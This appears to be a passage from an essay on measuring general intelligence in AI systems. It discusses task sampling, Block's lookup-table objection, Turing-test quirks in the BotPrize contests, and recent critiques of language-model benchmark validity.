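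An easy way to check for broader competence is to vary the tasks within one domain. Laird and colleagues suggest that a system with real competence in chess should also be able to teach the game, comment on a match and play variants such as Kriegspiel, in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces. A BotPrize winner could likewise be asked to explain why it retreated, coach a beginner or play on the same side as a person.

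Covering more domains requires a sample. If organisers drew 50 tasks at random, according to the weights p, and a system passed 40 of them, its average could be estimated at 80% with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 points. The true average would probably lie between 69% and 91%, a far narrower range than the one from a single contest, though 50 tasks are only a tiny share of all possible ones. The difficulty is in drawing the sample, because nobody has a list of all tasks with agreed weights. Spaun's builders chose its eight tasks themselves. ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles come closer to a random sample, but only of ARC-AGI puzzles. Laird and colleagues noted that the field did not even have a measure of how diverse a set of tasks is.

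### Behaviour and what produces it

Even a wide sample of tasks would show only what a system does. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour alone can never settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends on the internal processing that produces the behaviour. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent.

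Block's example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but all the intelligence seems to belong to the people who wrote the conversations.

Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation and looks up its replies. A judge with 100 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns could produce 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, different conversations. A system that stored a billion billion of them would hold only one in 10²². So in practice, a program that converses well on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

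Block's machine is easy to build for a fixed test, where it is just the "big switch" that could look up every diagnosis in the Pima set. His objection is therefore a practical problem for public datasets, and becomes purely philosophical only when the questions are hidden and extremely varied. Contests lie in between, since MirrorBot stored no answers but did copy its movements from other players.

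The standard reply to Block is that his view is chauvinistic. Intelligent Martians might process information quite differently from us, and it would be unreasonable to deny that they were intelligent for that reason. This is a good argument against requiring human-like processing, but Block doesn't need that requirement. One can accept that many kinds of processing are intelligent and still exclude a stored list. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper whose title reverses Block's, attacks his argument more directly by attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

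A program's internal processing matters to anyone who wants to use a contest result, even if only behaviour counts in the end, because it helps to predict behaviour in situations the contest did not include. For example, a judge who watched UT^2 only on a familiar level could not have known that it needed new recordings for a new one. Testers would learn a great deal by changing the level, the weapons or the opponent's style, without inspecting the program.

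Hingston cared only that a bot's inner workings worked, and counted nothing as cheating. Hingston also accepted that the test was about humans in particular, whereas critics of the Turing test have complained that it rewards quirks that have nothing to do with intelligence. Donald Michie gave the example that people asked for the plural of the invented word "platch" say "platchez" without thinking, and a machine would have to anticipate this habit to pass. Robert French noted that people recognise a word faster after a related one, so a machine might need to copy the delays as well. BotPrize teams similarly made their bots aim badly and react late.

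Someone who uses ACT-R to explain the human mind needs it to reproduce human quirks, since a model that recalls everything instantly is wrong about people, but someone who wants a capable system does not. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) mentions a "rational" Turing test that would suit the second aim, because it would reward intelligent behaviour whether or not it resembles a person's. The paper's other objections to the Turing test would still apply.

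### Measuring progress

If winning is a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, researchers need to measure something else. Laird and colleagues propose several properties, most of which the contests did not test.

| Property | What an evaluator would ask | How the contests treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Taskability | Can the system start on a new task without a programmer? | Almost all entries did only the tasks they were built for |
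| Instructability | Can another agent teach it new skills? | Rudy could learn to recognise an object from one picture, but this was unusual |
| Robustness | What happens if the task changes or some knowledge is missing or wrong? | Mostly tested by accident |
| Explainability | Can it say why it did something? | Rarely scored |
| Long-term existence | Does it keep learning over weeks or months? | Matches and demonstrations lasted minutes or hours |

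Long-term learning is the hardest of these to test. An organiser can rerun a ten-minute match many times, but not a month of experience, and each system's behaviour increasingly depends on its own history.

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition also emphasizes what goes into a system, because with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at one task. Incrementality is a similar idea, but Laird and colleagues also count the programmers' work. This difference matters for cognitive architectures. A Soar system may need few examples because a person has already written hundreds of rules, and a measure that counted only the examples would overstate how efficiently the system learns.

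Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and took part in the 2008 workshop behind Laird and colleagues' paper, is more pessimistic about measuring partial progress. Goertzel argues that general intelligence comes from close cooperation between many components, so a system with most of them may perform far worse than one would expect from how complete it is. A robot that can see, plan and speak but not grasp will score zero at fetching a cup, and a simple machine built only to fetch cups will beat it. Intermediate tests may therefore favour a project that is further from general intelligence.

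This is plausible, and the robot contests include examples of it. But it also lets any team blame a disappointing project on a missing component. To make the claim testable, a team would have to predict which abilities should appear when it adds the next component, and then show that they do.

Research on benchmarks for today's models raises many of the same questions. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks, with the help of 29 experts, for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define that quality, choose tasks and calculate scores. Only about 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The BotPrize had the same problem on a small scale.

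In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) criticise drawing broad claims from narrow scores, such as treating results on graduate-level exam questions as evidence of general reasoning. They want researchers to state the claim first and then ask what evidence would support it, as Laird and colleagues (2009) recommended for cognitive architectures.

According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, AI systems' scores are hard to interpret because the systems are brittle and narrow in scope. Systems in 2026 have a much wider scope than the contest entries had, but the details of a test can still change the result greatly, as the software around a model does on ARC-AGI-3. To find out what a score measures, evaluators can check whether it predicts success on other tasks.
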